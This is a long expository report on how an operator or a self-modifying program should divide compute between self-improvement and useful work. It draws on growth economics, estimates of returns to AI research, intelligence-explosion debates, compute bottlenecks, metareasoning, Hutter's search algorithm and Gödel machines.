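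In the compute model, full investment is the turnpike, and the operator leaves it 1/*g* before the end. An operator who doesn't know whether the system will run for ten years or fifteen should therefore do the same thing in year 1 either way. The horizon affects the decision only when the earliest plausible end is near.

Biologists found the same switch in insects whose colonies live for a single season. Workers die before winter, and only the young queens and males carry the colony's genes into the next year. A colony can use its food to raise more workers, who gather more food, or to raise queens and males. In 1976 Macevicz and Oster calculated that it should raise only workers until about one generation before the end of the season, and only queens and males after that. The thesis *Optimal time–energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects* used the model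 to explain sudden switches in two species of wasp. It also found that if returns to food diminish, raising workers alongside queens and males can be best.

Many real colonies do switch gradually. Oster and Wilson argued that they do so to spread their risks, because the length of the season is uncertain. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (2007) tested this explanation for a bee, *Lasioglossum malachurum*, whose season averages 50 foraging days and typically varies by about 5 days. In the paper's calculations, uncertainty made the best switch earlier, but the switch stayed abrupt unless seasons varied far more than they do for this bee. The paper suggests other possible causes, such as colony growth that slows with size, or conflict between the queen and her workers. Likewise, an AI company that divides its compute every year is not necessarily hedging against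 an uncertain horizon, since diminishing returns would be enough to explain the division.

In the bee example, improvements wear out because workers die. By the paper's estimates, each worker can provide for about 0.15 young a day and has a 5% chance of dying each day. Deaths affect the timing of the switch just as discounting does. With *g* = 0.15 and ρ = 0.05, the switch comes about eight days before the end of the season, instead of just under seven if workers never died. In a computing system, efficiency gains that become obsolete would have the same effect.

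### Waiting for better machines

In all these models the operator pays for improvement with lost output. Sometimes, though, improvement arrives from outside, and an operator only has to wait for it. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out in 1999 how long to wait before starting a large calculation. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and that the researcher can buy only one computer. If the job would take *N* months on today's machine and the researcher waits *w* months before buying, it finishes after

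*w* + *N* × 2^(−*w*/18) months.

A short delay is worthwhile if it shortens the run by more than the delay, which happens when the run would take longer than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. A researcher with a shorter job should start at once, and one with a longer job should wait until new machines can do it in 26 months. For example, a 41.2-month job should start after a year and will finish about three months sooner than if it had started immediately. For a 100-month job, the best delay is 35 months, and the work finishes after 61 months, including the delay.

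The 26 months are again 1/*g*, where *g* is now the growth rate of computing power. But this time the wait ends, which Gottbrath and colleagues noted with relief, since otherwise "we would never get anything done". It ends because the job has a fixed size and the researcher wants it finished as early as possible.

In astronomy, *Computational Asteroseismology* cites the rule. A computer with only 16 processors could soon have matched the parallel computer built for that work. However, the rule depends on a forecast. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If hardware improves more slowly than expected, a researcher who waits loses time for little gain.

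### The longest sensible training run

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to training AI models. A developer with a fixed budget and a deadline must decide when to buy chips and start training. Waiting gets better chips for the same money but leaves less time to run them. Total compute is proportional to the chips' performance per dollar at purchase multiplied by the time left, and it is largest when the run lasts 1/*g*, where *g* is the growth rate of performance per dollar. A longer run would use less compute than a competitor's run that started later and finished on the same day.

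The best length for a training run depends on what improves while the developer waits. Progress in algorithms shortens it if the developer has to commit to a training method at the start, and rising budgets shorten it if the developer has to spend all the money at once. Epoch AI later updated the estimate to assume faster progress in algorithms, a threefold improvement each year.

| What improves during the wait | Combined growth rate per year | Longest sensible run |
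|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and algorithms, updated | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

A developer who can add new chips during a run has no reason to wait for a larger budget. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues extended their analysis to cover this case with a fixed training method. Using their original growth rates, they found that the limit on a run's length was 10.2 months. The updated estimate leaves out budgets for the same reason. It ranges from 6 to 14 months, mostly because nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI also found that the training time of the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, training time would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

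Developers do not seem to plan their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* found that 95 training runs used chips that were on average two and a half years old and cost roughly twice as much per operation as the best available. New chips come out every year or two, so a delay of a few months often brings no better hardware. Developers can also reuse or rent out their chips after a run, which makes a late purchase less wasteful than the model assumes. The longest run lasted six months, within most of the calculated limits. In a reply, a researcher at Epoch AI agreed that developers mainly weigh further gains from training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

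The calculation also treats better algorithms as arriving from outside, like better chips, even though they come from improvement compute, often at the same company or its competitors. If every developer stopped experimenting and waited, only hardware would keep improving, and training runs of about three years would make sense again.

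## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Improvements usually get harder to find as research progresses, because people tend to find the easiest ones first. The constant-rate model leaves this out, so in that model a system that is already 50 times more efficient gains its next doubling as quickly as it gained its first. Growth economists have an equation that accounts for the increasing difficulty, and using it changes how long an operator should keep improving a system and what share of compute should go to that work.

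### The research equation

In the terms used here, the equation is

yearly change in *A* = *k* × (*sC*)^λ × *A*^φ,

where *sC* is the improvement compute and *k* is a constant that sets the overall speed. Charles Jones introduced this form in "R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth" (1995), with researchers in place of machines.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of machines doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number increases progress by only 41%, because some machines try the same ideas or wait for one another's results.

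The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects later progress. If φ is 1, a fixed amount of research raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If φ is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help later ones, but percentage growth still slows. At 0, the same research adds the same absolute amount to efficiency each year, and below 0 the absolute gains shrink.

Earlier growth models assumed that φ was 1. Jones objected that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown roughly fivefold since 1950, while economic growth had not sped up. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found the same pattern in fields from farming to computer chips. By their estimate, keeping up the usual doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI research has used up some easy gains too.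 One example, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is removing duplicated text from training data, which developers can do only once.

### When better AI does the research

If an AI system does its own research, efficiency affects progress in a second way. A doubling of efficiency lets the same machines do the work of twice as many researchers. The research input is then *A* × *sC* instead of *sC*, and the equation becomes

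yearly change in *A* = *k* × (*sC*)^λ × *A*^(φ + λ).

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *k* × (*sC*)^λ × *A*^(φ + λ − 1). With fixed hardware and a fixed improvement share, only the last factor changes. Growth therefore speeds up if φ + λ is greater than 1. As long as φ is below 1, this is the same as

*r* = λ/(1 − φ) > 1.

The ratio *r*, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is steady, and this case is the constant-rate model. Setting λ to 1 and φ to 0 gives the original version of that model, in which efficiency grows at *g* × *s*. Setting both to 0.5 gives the version with √*s*.

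*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, illustrates the difference with a system whose first doubling takes a month. If nobody duplicates work, each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long.

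| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fifth | Efficiency after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 55 days | 100 days | 14 times the original |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 64 times |
| 1.3 | 26 days | 22 days | 16 days | About 12,600 times |

With an *r* of 1.3, efficiency becomes infinite in less than seven months, so the equation must fail before then. Forethought points out that *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits, where more research would not help. Progress can still be fast when *r* is below 1. At 0.7, efficiency rises about 46-fold in the first year. Duplicated effort makes the slowdown gentler for a given *r*. With λ at 0.5 and *r* still at 0.7, each doubling takes 16% longer than the last instead of 35%.

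Diminishing returns bring forward the moment when an operator with a deadline should stop improving the system. If λ is 1 and *r* is at most 1, the operator should still improve as long as the growth rate under full investment, multiplied by the time left, exceeds 1. Now, however, the growth rate falls along the way. If it starts at *g*, the switch to tasks should come after

*r* × (*T* − 1/*g*) years.

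In the ten-year example with *g* = 0.5, the operator should switch after 8 years if *r* is 1 and after 5.6 years if it is 0.7. The lower *r* reduces total output from 109 to 28, which is still almost three times what the operator would get by never improving the system. If *r* is 1.3, the equation gives infinite efficiency before the ten years end, and the best plan depends on the physical limits.

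### The best share over the long run

Efficiency can keep growing even if *r* is below 1, as long as the compute stock also grows. The extra machines make up for the increasing difficulty of research. Growth then settles at a steady rate, and the best improvement share settles at a constant value.

Let *g_A* and *g_Y* be the growth rates of efficiency and output, and let φ' be φ + λ when AI does the research and φ otherwise. To find the best share, suppose the operator briefly increases improvement compute by 1%.

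- Output falls at a rate of 1% × *s*/(1 − *s*), because the machines come from tasks.
- Efficiency moves ahead of its planned path, at a rate of 1% × λ × *g_A*.
- A 1% lead in efficiency adds 1% to output at first. The lead then shrinks at a rate of (1 − φ') × *g_A*, because progress is harder from a higher level. Output as a whole grows at *g_Y*, and the operator discounts it at ρ. Over all later years, the lead is worth 1% of current output divided by ρ − *g_Y* + (1 − φ') × *g_A*.

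At the best share, the loss equals the gain:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = λ × *g_A* / (ρ − *g_Y* + (1 − φ') × *g_A*).

Suppose the compute stock grows by 20% a year, λ is 0.5 and φ' is 0. Efficiency then grows by 10% a year and output by 30%. The best share is 29% with a discount rate of 0.32, 20% with 0.4, and 11% with 0.6.

A discount rate of 0.4 may look high because the formula needs a rate above *g_Y*, since otherwise the discounted total is again infinite. If value instead rises with the logarithm of output, *g_Y* drops out of the formula, and a discount rate of 0.1 gives the same 20%.

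The share in this example never exceeds a third, however patient the operator is. When AI does the research, the ceiling on the share is *r*, which here is 0.5/1.5, or one third, because φ is −0.5. As *r* approaches 1, the ceiling approaches 100%, and the operator is back in the constant-rate model, where waiting another year always looks better. Above 1 there is no steady growth, so the formula does not apply. If *r* is below 1 and the compute stock stops growing, the rate of progress gradually falls towards zero, and so does the best share.

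### Yudkowsky's argument about reinvested thinking

People were arguing about whether self-improvement would accelerate long before anyone estimated *r* for AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treated this as an open question in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013). He asked how much additional thinking a system gets back if it uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each splitting atom causes more than one other to split.

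Yudkowsky inferred from human evolution that the returns to better thinking did not fall off sharply as our ancestors' brains grew. Those brains more than tripled in size over a few million years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would have stopped favouring larger brains if the extra tissue had brought little benefit. On this view, the slow progress of human science is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it might seem, because the brains doing the research stayed the same. In the research equation, letting the researchers improve too changes φ to φ + λ.

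The evolutionary evidence can be read in other ways. Natural selection favours traits that increase reproduction, and a larger brain's advantage in competition with other humans could have outweighed its drawbacks even if it was only slightly better at solving problems. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in "Takeoff speeds" (2018) that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technological ability. The leap to humans may therefore reflect a change in what evolution favoured, whereas AI developers already try to make their systems useful. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length, expected progress to come from many innovations shared across the economy, which would make it hard for one system to get far ahead of everyone else.

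Moving from φ to φ + λ doesn't guarantee an explosion either, because φ may be so low that *r* stays below 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue against Good that an explosion may not follow even if AI takes over all the research. Yudkowsky had called for formal return curves that people could check against history. The estimates of *r* are an attempt to do that, though with only a few years of relevant history.

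### Estimates of *r* for AI software

When growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* before AI has taken over any research. Cunningham and colleagues use the simplest version of this calculation. Each year, the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen to about a third of what it was, while AI companies' staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled, so *r* is about 1.

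The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts these gains into equivalent increases in computing time and uses the number of tests run on proposed changes as the research input. It estimates the returns to software R&D at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 is possible but less likely.

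Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two types of mathematical software. Its central estimates of *r* were all above 1, but for each field it had only an average rate of progress and a count of authors who had published on the subject. For comparison, Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy imply an *r* of about 0.32.

Forethought raised Epoch AI's estimates of *r* for two reasons. Better training methods multiply the gains from better ways of using a trained model, and new capabilities matter as well as lower costs. Each of these could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, so Forethought's best guess was 1 to 4. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because past software progress may have depended on growing hardware. The sequel, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), by Tom Davidson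 and Thomas Houlden, also relies on Epoch AI's work, so the agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes new estimates from the number of published papers and explains why such figures could be wrong in either direction. Papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that became part of nearly every language model. Figures for AI companies leave out university research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth of research input and so raise the estimate of *r*.

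Growing compute creates the opposite problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that software and compute improved together, so gains that seem to come from better software may have needed more compute. In that case, *r* would be lower with fixed hardware. Most estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how much compute a trained model needs to run.

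Tadepalli tries to correct this last fault. The estimate relies mainly on the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, combined with three estimates of training efficiency. Efficiency on this measure grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The resulting *r* is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

| Estimate | Area | Central value | Range |
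|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | AI software, fixed hardware | – | 0.5–2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | – |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Almost every range includes 1, so we cannot tell from the data whether progress with fixed hardware would speed up or slow down. The operator could therefore face a 50% ceiling on the long-run share, or no ceiling at all.

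### Before AI does all the research

Tadepalli adds a second condition to an *r* above 1: acceleration also requires that AI can do all the research, or takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. If AI becomes cheaper to run but learns few new research tasks, the tasks left to people slow the research overall. Learning new tasks also gives the same machines more work to cover unless AI becomes cheaper to run.

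To estimate how fast AI is taking over research tasks, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people need for each task and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. If research tasks vary in length as METR's do, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Part of the trend comes from growing compute, so Tadepalli attributes 46% of the trend to software. On this estimate, capability is improving about three times as fast as the second condition requires. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs across their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. Uncertainty about the growth of efficiency contributes more to the figure than all the other inputs combined.

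Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI already contributes enough to make progress accelerate. They measure capability in points on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. They calculate that, without more people or compute, progress accelerates only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that its models made them about four times as productive. Those models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, which works out to 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to overstate such gains and staff time is only one input to research. But it has been rising, so it may eventually reach 15%.

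Even a real acceleration may be short. Suppose that a process has two steps, that its total compute is the sum of what each step uses, and that AI reduces the compute needed for only the first. As the first step's compute approaches zero, the second accounts for almost all of the total, and further gains in the first barely matter. Some steps also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed, so its speed can at most double. An operator who sees rapid gains from this kind of work should not expect them to continue at the same rate.

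### Can more researchers replace experiments?

The equation so far covers only the thinking part of research. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and a large experiment can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the compute for experiments stays the same, most of them may have no compute to test their ideas.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough careful thinking can make up for missing experiments. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of experiment compute limits progress however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies with fixed hardware:

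- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates if φ + λ exceeds 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, only part of λ counts. If experiments have a weight of two thirds in research, the condition is that φ + λ/3 exceeds 1.
- If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which the evidence on ideas getting harder to find makes implausible.

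One estimate of σ, 2.58, is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during this time, and the companies responded by buying so much more of it that it took up a growing share of their research spending. This suggests that compute can replace labour.

But the most advanced models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, they found that each experiment had become more expensive relative to labour, yet the companies had kept paying for them, which suggests that researchers cannot do without them. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

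The data are too weak to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The error would matter little if the true ratio was different but constant, but if the ratio changed, the number of large experiments changed too, and the second estimate could be badly wrong.

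Ho and Whitfill took the middle case, σ = 1. They put the weight of compute at about two thirds, based on its share of research spending. This reduces the effective *r* to a third of its original value. Their highest estimate, 1.89 for language models, becomes 0.63, and progress with fixed hardware slows.

The main critics of the bottleneck argument accept that experiments matter but dispute how soon the need for them would stop an acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson examines a σ of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI researchers could raise the pace of software progress at most about 30-fold. This limit rules out endless acceleration but would still allow an enormous change. A lower σ makes the limit much lower, and a σ of 0.5 allows only a doubling if the two inputs start out equally important.

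Researchers may also be able to learn more from each experiment. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth as much compute. Large numbers of AI researchers could also check experiments for errors before running them, end them early if they are failing, and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as writing better instructions for an existing model.

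Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Both inputs then grow together, and the condition is again that *r* exceeds 1, whatever the value of σ. This argument holds only if experiments stay the same size. Whitfill and Wu point out that the gain cancels out if developers use the freed compute to train larger models and then need larger experiments.

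Even if there is no explosion, the dispute affects the best improvement share through φ', which includes all, part or none of λ, depending on how well AI researchers can replace experiments. In the earlier example, the compute stock grows by 20% a year, the discount rate is 0.4, λ is 0.5 and φ is −0.5.

| Can AI researchers replace experiments? | φ' | Growth of efficiency | Best improvement share |
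|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (σ above 1) | 0 | 10% a year | 20% |
| Partly (σ = 1, two-thirds weight on experiments) | −0.33 | 7.5% | 14% |
| No (σ below 1) | −0.5 | 6.7% | 12.5% |

The operator also has to divide the improvement compute between running AI researchers and running their experiments. In the middle row, two thirds should go to experiments. In the last row, the experiments' share should rise towards 100% as AI researchers need less compute, because a few machines can then generate all the ideas that the rest can test.

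## How a program can divide its own time

So far, this report has assumed that an operator outside the system chooses the split and knows the growth rate, the horizon and how much compute each project needs. A program that divides its own time has to estimate these things while it runs, which takes time away from tasks and improvement. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations are worth the time they take. Most research on it concerns single decisions, such as the next move in a game, but the same reasoning applies to a program that rewrites itself.

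### The value of a computation

In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the standard definition of the value of a computation. It is the expected gain from the better decision the computation may produce, minus the loss from the time the computation takes.

Suppose a program can do a job by method A, which takes 10 seconds, or by method B, which takes either 5 or 15 seconds with equal probability. Without more information, the expected time is 10 seconds for either method. A one-second test would show how long B will take, so the program could use B when it takes 5 seconds and A otherwise. The job would then take 7.5 seconds on average, not counting the test. That is 2.5 seconds less, and the test takes one second, so the net saving is 1.5 seconds.

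If the test took three seconds, its value would be −0.5. If B took either 11 or 19 seconds, the program would choose A whatever the test showed, so the value of a one-second test would be −1. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists these as the two situations in which a program should not compute, when the delay outweighs the gain and when the result cannot change what the program does.

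The definition also limits how long a program should deliberate. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the loss from running one computation. In the example, knowing B's speed in advance would save 2.5 seconds, so a program with one-second tests should run at most 2.5 tests on average.

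A single decision can take much longer than average. Suppose one move in a game succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The program can simulate the second move any number of times. If each simulation takes little enough time, the program should continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. From a tie, the next two simulations lead to another tie with probability 4/9, so the program is still undecided after 20 simulations about three times in 10,000. It may end up using more time than the decision was worth. Each further simulation was still the right choice when it was made, because the time already used could not be recovered.

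### Why the choice cannot be perfect

One computation may lead to another, which makes the value of the first harder to calculate. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives Russell and Wefald's full definition of this value: the expected improvement from doing the computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for the whole sequence of computations. To calculate this value exactly, a program must work out the best continuation after every possible result, which can take far longer than the job itself.

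The program could first decide how much time to spend on this calculation. But that decision also takes time, so the program would have to decide how long to spend on it, and so on without end. At some level it has to apply a rule without checking whether the rule is worth the time. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that perfect metareasoning is intractable, but that some metareasoning can still be better than none.

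The usual rule is a short-sighted one that compares acting now with acting after each possible computation, as if the program could do at most one more before it has to act. This gives the right answer for methods A and B, but it can fail when the program needs two results before it would change its choice of action.

Suppose a method C takes 2 seconds if neither of two obstacles is present and 20 seconds otherwise. Each obstacle is present half the time, and testing for each one takes a second. If the first test finds no obstacle, C has an expected time of 11 seconds, so the program would still choose A, which takes 10. The short-sighted rule therefore gives the first test a value of −1 second, and the program never runs it. But a quarter of the time both tests would find nothing, and the program would save 8 seconds by using C, for an average saving of 2 seconds. The tests take only 1.5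 seconds on average, because the second is needed only if the first finds no obstacle, so testing would save half a second on average.

Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy continues computing whenever this rule does, so the rule may stop too early but never too late. They proposed a less extreme "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same option. This rule would run both tests of method C, but it can still miss a gain that depends on testing two different methods.

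In tests on simple choices and on the board game Go, rules of this kind did better than a popular method based on the mathematics of slot machines. A gambler who tries a bad machine loses money, but simulating a bad move takes a program no more time than simulating a good one. The slot-machine method therefore avoids unpromising moves too much. It also has no rule for when to stop simulating and play.

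Callaway and colleagues' program does much of the work before the task arrives. Because the short-sighted estimate is usually too low and the value of perfect information is too high, the program learns from practice problems how to weight the two. This practice is improvement compute, so the break-even rule applies to it.

### Planning a job and doing it

In many jobs, a program first plans how to solve a problem and then carries out the plan. Time used for planning is not available for execution. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studied how to divide a program's time between the two.

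A simple case shows how the best division depends on the job. Suppose a job takes *W* seconds without planning, and planning for *m* seconds reduces this to *W* × *e*^(−*m*/10), or by about 10% for each second. The total time is then

*m* + *W* × *e*^(−*m*/10).

Planning for longer saves more time than it takes only while execution would still last more than 10 seconds, so the program should plan until it could finish the job in 10 seconds, and then start. This is the same rule as switching from improvement to tasks 1/*g* before the end, because planning here shortens the job at a constant percentage rate.

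| Time without planning | Best planning time | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 12.5 seconds | 2.2 | 12.2 | 0.3 |
| 25 seconds | 9.2 | 19.2 | 5.8 |
| 100 seconds | 23.0 | 33.0 | 67.0 |

The program also needs time to work out the division. Horvitz and Breese treat this time as constant, which does not change the best planning time but may make planning pointless. If the calculation takes half a second, a program with a 12.5-second job should skip it and start the job at once. Because the program only has to evaluate a formula, it also avoids the regress of deciding how long to spend deciding. But somebody must have measured beforehand how quickly planning shortens a job, just as the designers of the Jikes compiler measured its speed in advance.

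Horvitz later applied similar reasoning to idle time in "Principles and Applications of Continual Computation" (2001). Suppose a program knows how likely each problem is to come next, and each second spent preparing for the problem that arrives saves one second later. The program should finish solving the most likely problem before starting on the next most likely. A second spent on a problem with a 60% chance of arriving saves 0.6 seconds on average, compared with 0.3 for a problem with a 30% chance, so dividing the time between them would save less time.

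With diminishing returns, the program should switch sooner. Once a second of preparation for the likelier problem saves less than half a second, preparing for the other problem is more useful. A recent use of the same idea is to write notes before a user's questions arrive, as in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. If the program is busy, each second of preparation delays the current task by a second, so it has to save more than one second on average. This usually means that the preparation must help with several later problems.

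### Hutter's fixed shares

A program can also use its time to look for a better program. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes an algorithm that does this with a fixed division of time. It starts with a precise specification of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes side by side:

- The first gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for any that show that some other program always gives the same answer within a stated time bound.
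- The second gets another 10%. It calculates what these time bounds are for the current input, since a program that is fast on one input may be slow on another.
- The third gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound found so far for a limited number of steps. If the program doesn't finish, the process doubles the limit and starts again with whichever program now has the lowest bound.

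Take any program that provably solves the problem within a provable time bound. Hutter's algorithm needs at most

5 × the bound + *d* × the time needed to calculate the bound + *c*.

The constants *d* and *c* depend on the program but not on the input. If the bound is easy to calculate, then on large enough inputs the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest such program, even if nobody has discovered that program yet. The factor of 5 comes from the third process, which may need four times as many steps as the bound because of the restarts and gets only 80% of the time (4/0.8 = 5). Giving it 98% would lower the factor to about 4.1, but the other two processes would run at a tenth of their speed, making both constants ten times as large.

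Hutter has to restrict the comparison to provable programs because the mathematician Manuel Blum showed that for some problems, every program has a faster alternative.

The additive constant, *c*, makes the algorithm useless in practice because it includes the time needed to reach the right proof, and the number of possible proofs doubles with each additional bit of length. A proof of 1,000 bits is shorter than two lines of text, but reaching it could take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶.

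By the break-even rule, this improvement project uses so much compute, *K*, that no number of tasks could recover it. Hutter points out that a program that solves the same problem repeatedly can continue the proof search from one input to the next, so it has to spend *K* only once. That does not help much when *K* is 10³⁰⁰ steps. He also suggests that more sophisticated theorem provers could reduce *K*.

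Computer scientists often ignore such constants because they compare algorithms on ever larger inputs. MacFie (2016), in *Analysis of Algorithms and Partial Algorithms*, proposes scoring an algorithm by its expected discounted reward instead, so that an answer loses value with each step of computation. At any ordinary discount rate, an algorithm that first needs 10³⁰⁰ steps would score practically zero. MacFie also describes a routine that searches for higher-scoring theorem provers, and suggests that an AI system could use some of its compute to run it, but gives no rule for how much.

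### Counting the time lost to the search

Hutter's division stays at 10%, 10% and 80% even if the search is hopeless or nearly finished. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that could change the division, along with any other part of itself. A Gödel machine starts with ordinary code for its tasks and a second part that searches for proofs. It also holds a formal description of its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and its utility, which is usually the total reward it expects over the rest of its lifetime. When it finds a proof that a rewrite would raise this utility, it carries out the rewrite.

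The proof must show that rewriting now is better than keeping the existing code. Because the existing code would continue searching, that alternative includes any better rewrite the machine might find later and the time needed to find it. Schmidhuber concludes that a proven rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that the machine could not expect to do better by waiting.

Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and can rewrite itself only once. It has found a rewrite that would double its output, from 1 unit an hour to 2. If it switches now, it will produce 200 units. It could instead spend 20 hours, producing nothing, searching for a rewrite that would triple its output. In the remaining 80 hours it would produce 240 units if the search succeeded, or 160 using the first rewrite if it failed. Searching is better only if the chance of success is above one half. If the machine had only 40 hours left,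 even a successful search would yield only 60 units, compared with 80 from switching at once.

Schmidhuber's own example has an even shorter deadline. It is eight in the evening, the agent's fridge is empty, and the shops close at half past eight. The agent will go hungry if it doesn't leave soon, so it has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket. It should make a small rewrite that sends it to the shop now, and leave the details of the route and its plans for tomorrow until later. Schmidhuber expects the benefit of such a limited change to be easier to prove than the benefit of a complete redesign.

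But the machine still has to find the proof in time to use it. Its initial search gives each method of finding proofs a fixed fraction of the time. If a method could produce the proof in one second but gets only a millionth of the time, the search will take about 12 days. The machine can speed up its own search, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

Schmidhuber lists changing the ratio of time between proof search and tasks, which is the machine's improvement share, among the simplest possible rewrites. If the best behaviour is to repeat a single rewarding action as fast as possible, the machine could delete its proof searcher. In another example, a machine with a life of 100 years uses the first ten to build faster hardware. If it earns no reward in those years and its reward is proportional to its speed afterwards, the new hardware has to be more than 11% faster to make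 up for the lost reward.

The guarantee covers only changes that the machine can prove are beneficial. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also miss many provable ones. If the machine cannot prove that a rewrite is better than further search, it keeps searching, even if that wastes time. The designers also choose how time is initially divided between tasks and search, and nothing guarantees that their choice is good.

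In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Steunebrink described the machine as a Solver, which does the tasks, a Searcher, which looks for improvements, and a Scheduler, which divides the time between them. The Searcher can rewrite all three. His implementation was unfinished, but he had built a system in which a program could inspect itself at any of about 50 million moments per second. He contrasted this with a machine that may modify itself only at two o'clock each morning, and so controls what it changes but not when. He was unsure how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself. More recent agents that edit their own code generally test a change instead of proving its value.

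### Work, play and dreams

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also worked on a less formal way to divide a machine's time, based on when its users need it. Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues (2013), in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, distinguish three activities:

- Work is pursuing the goals that users have set. The machine relies on what it already knows and does not explore, though it may use spare processing power to learn from surprising events.
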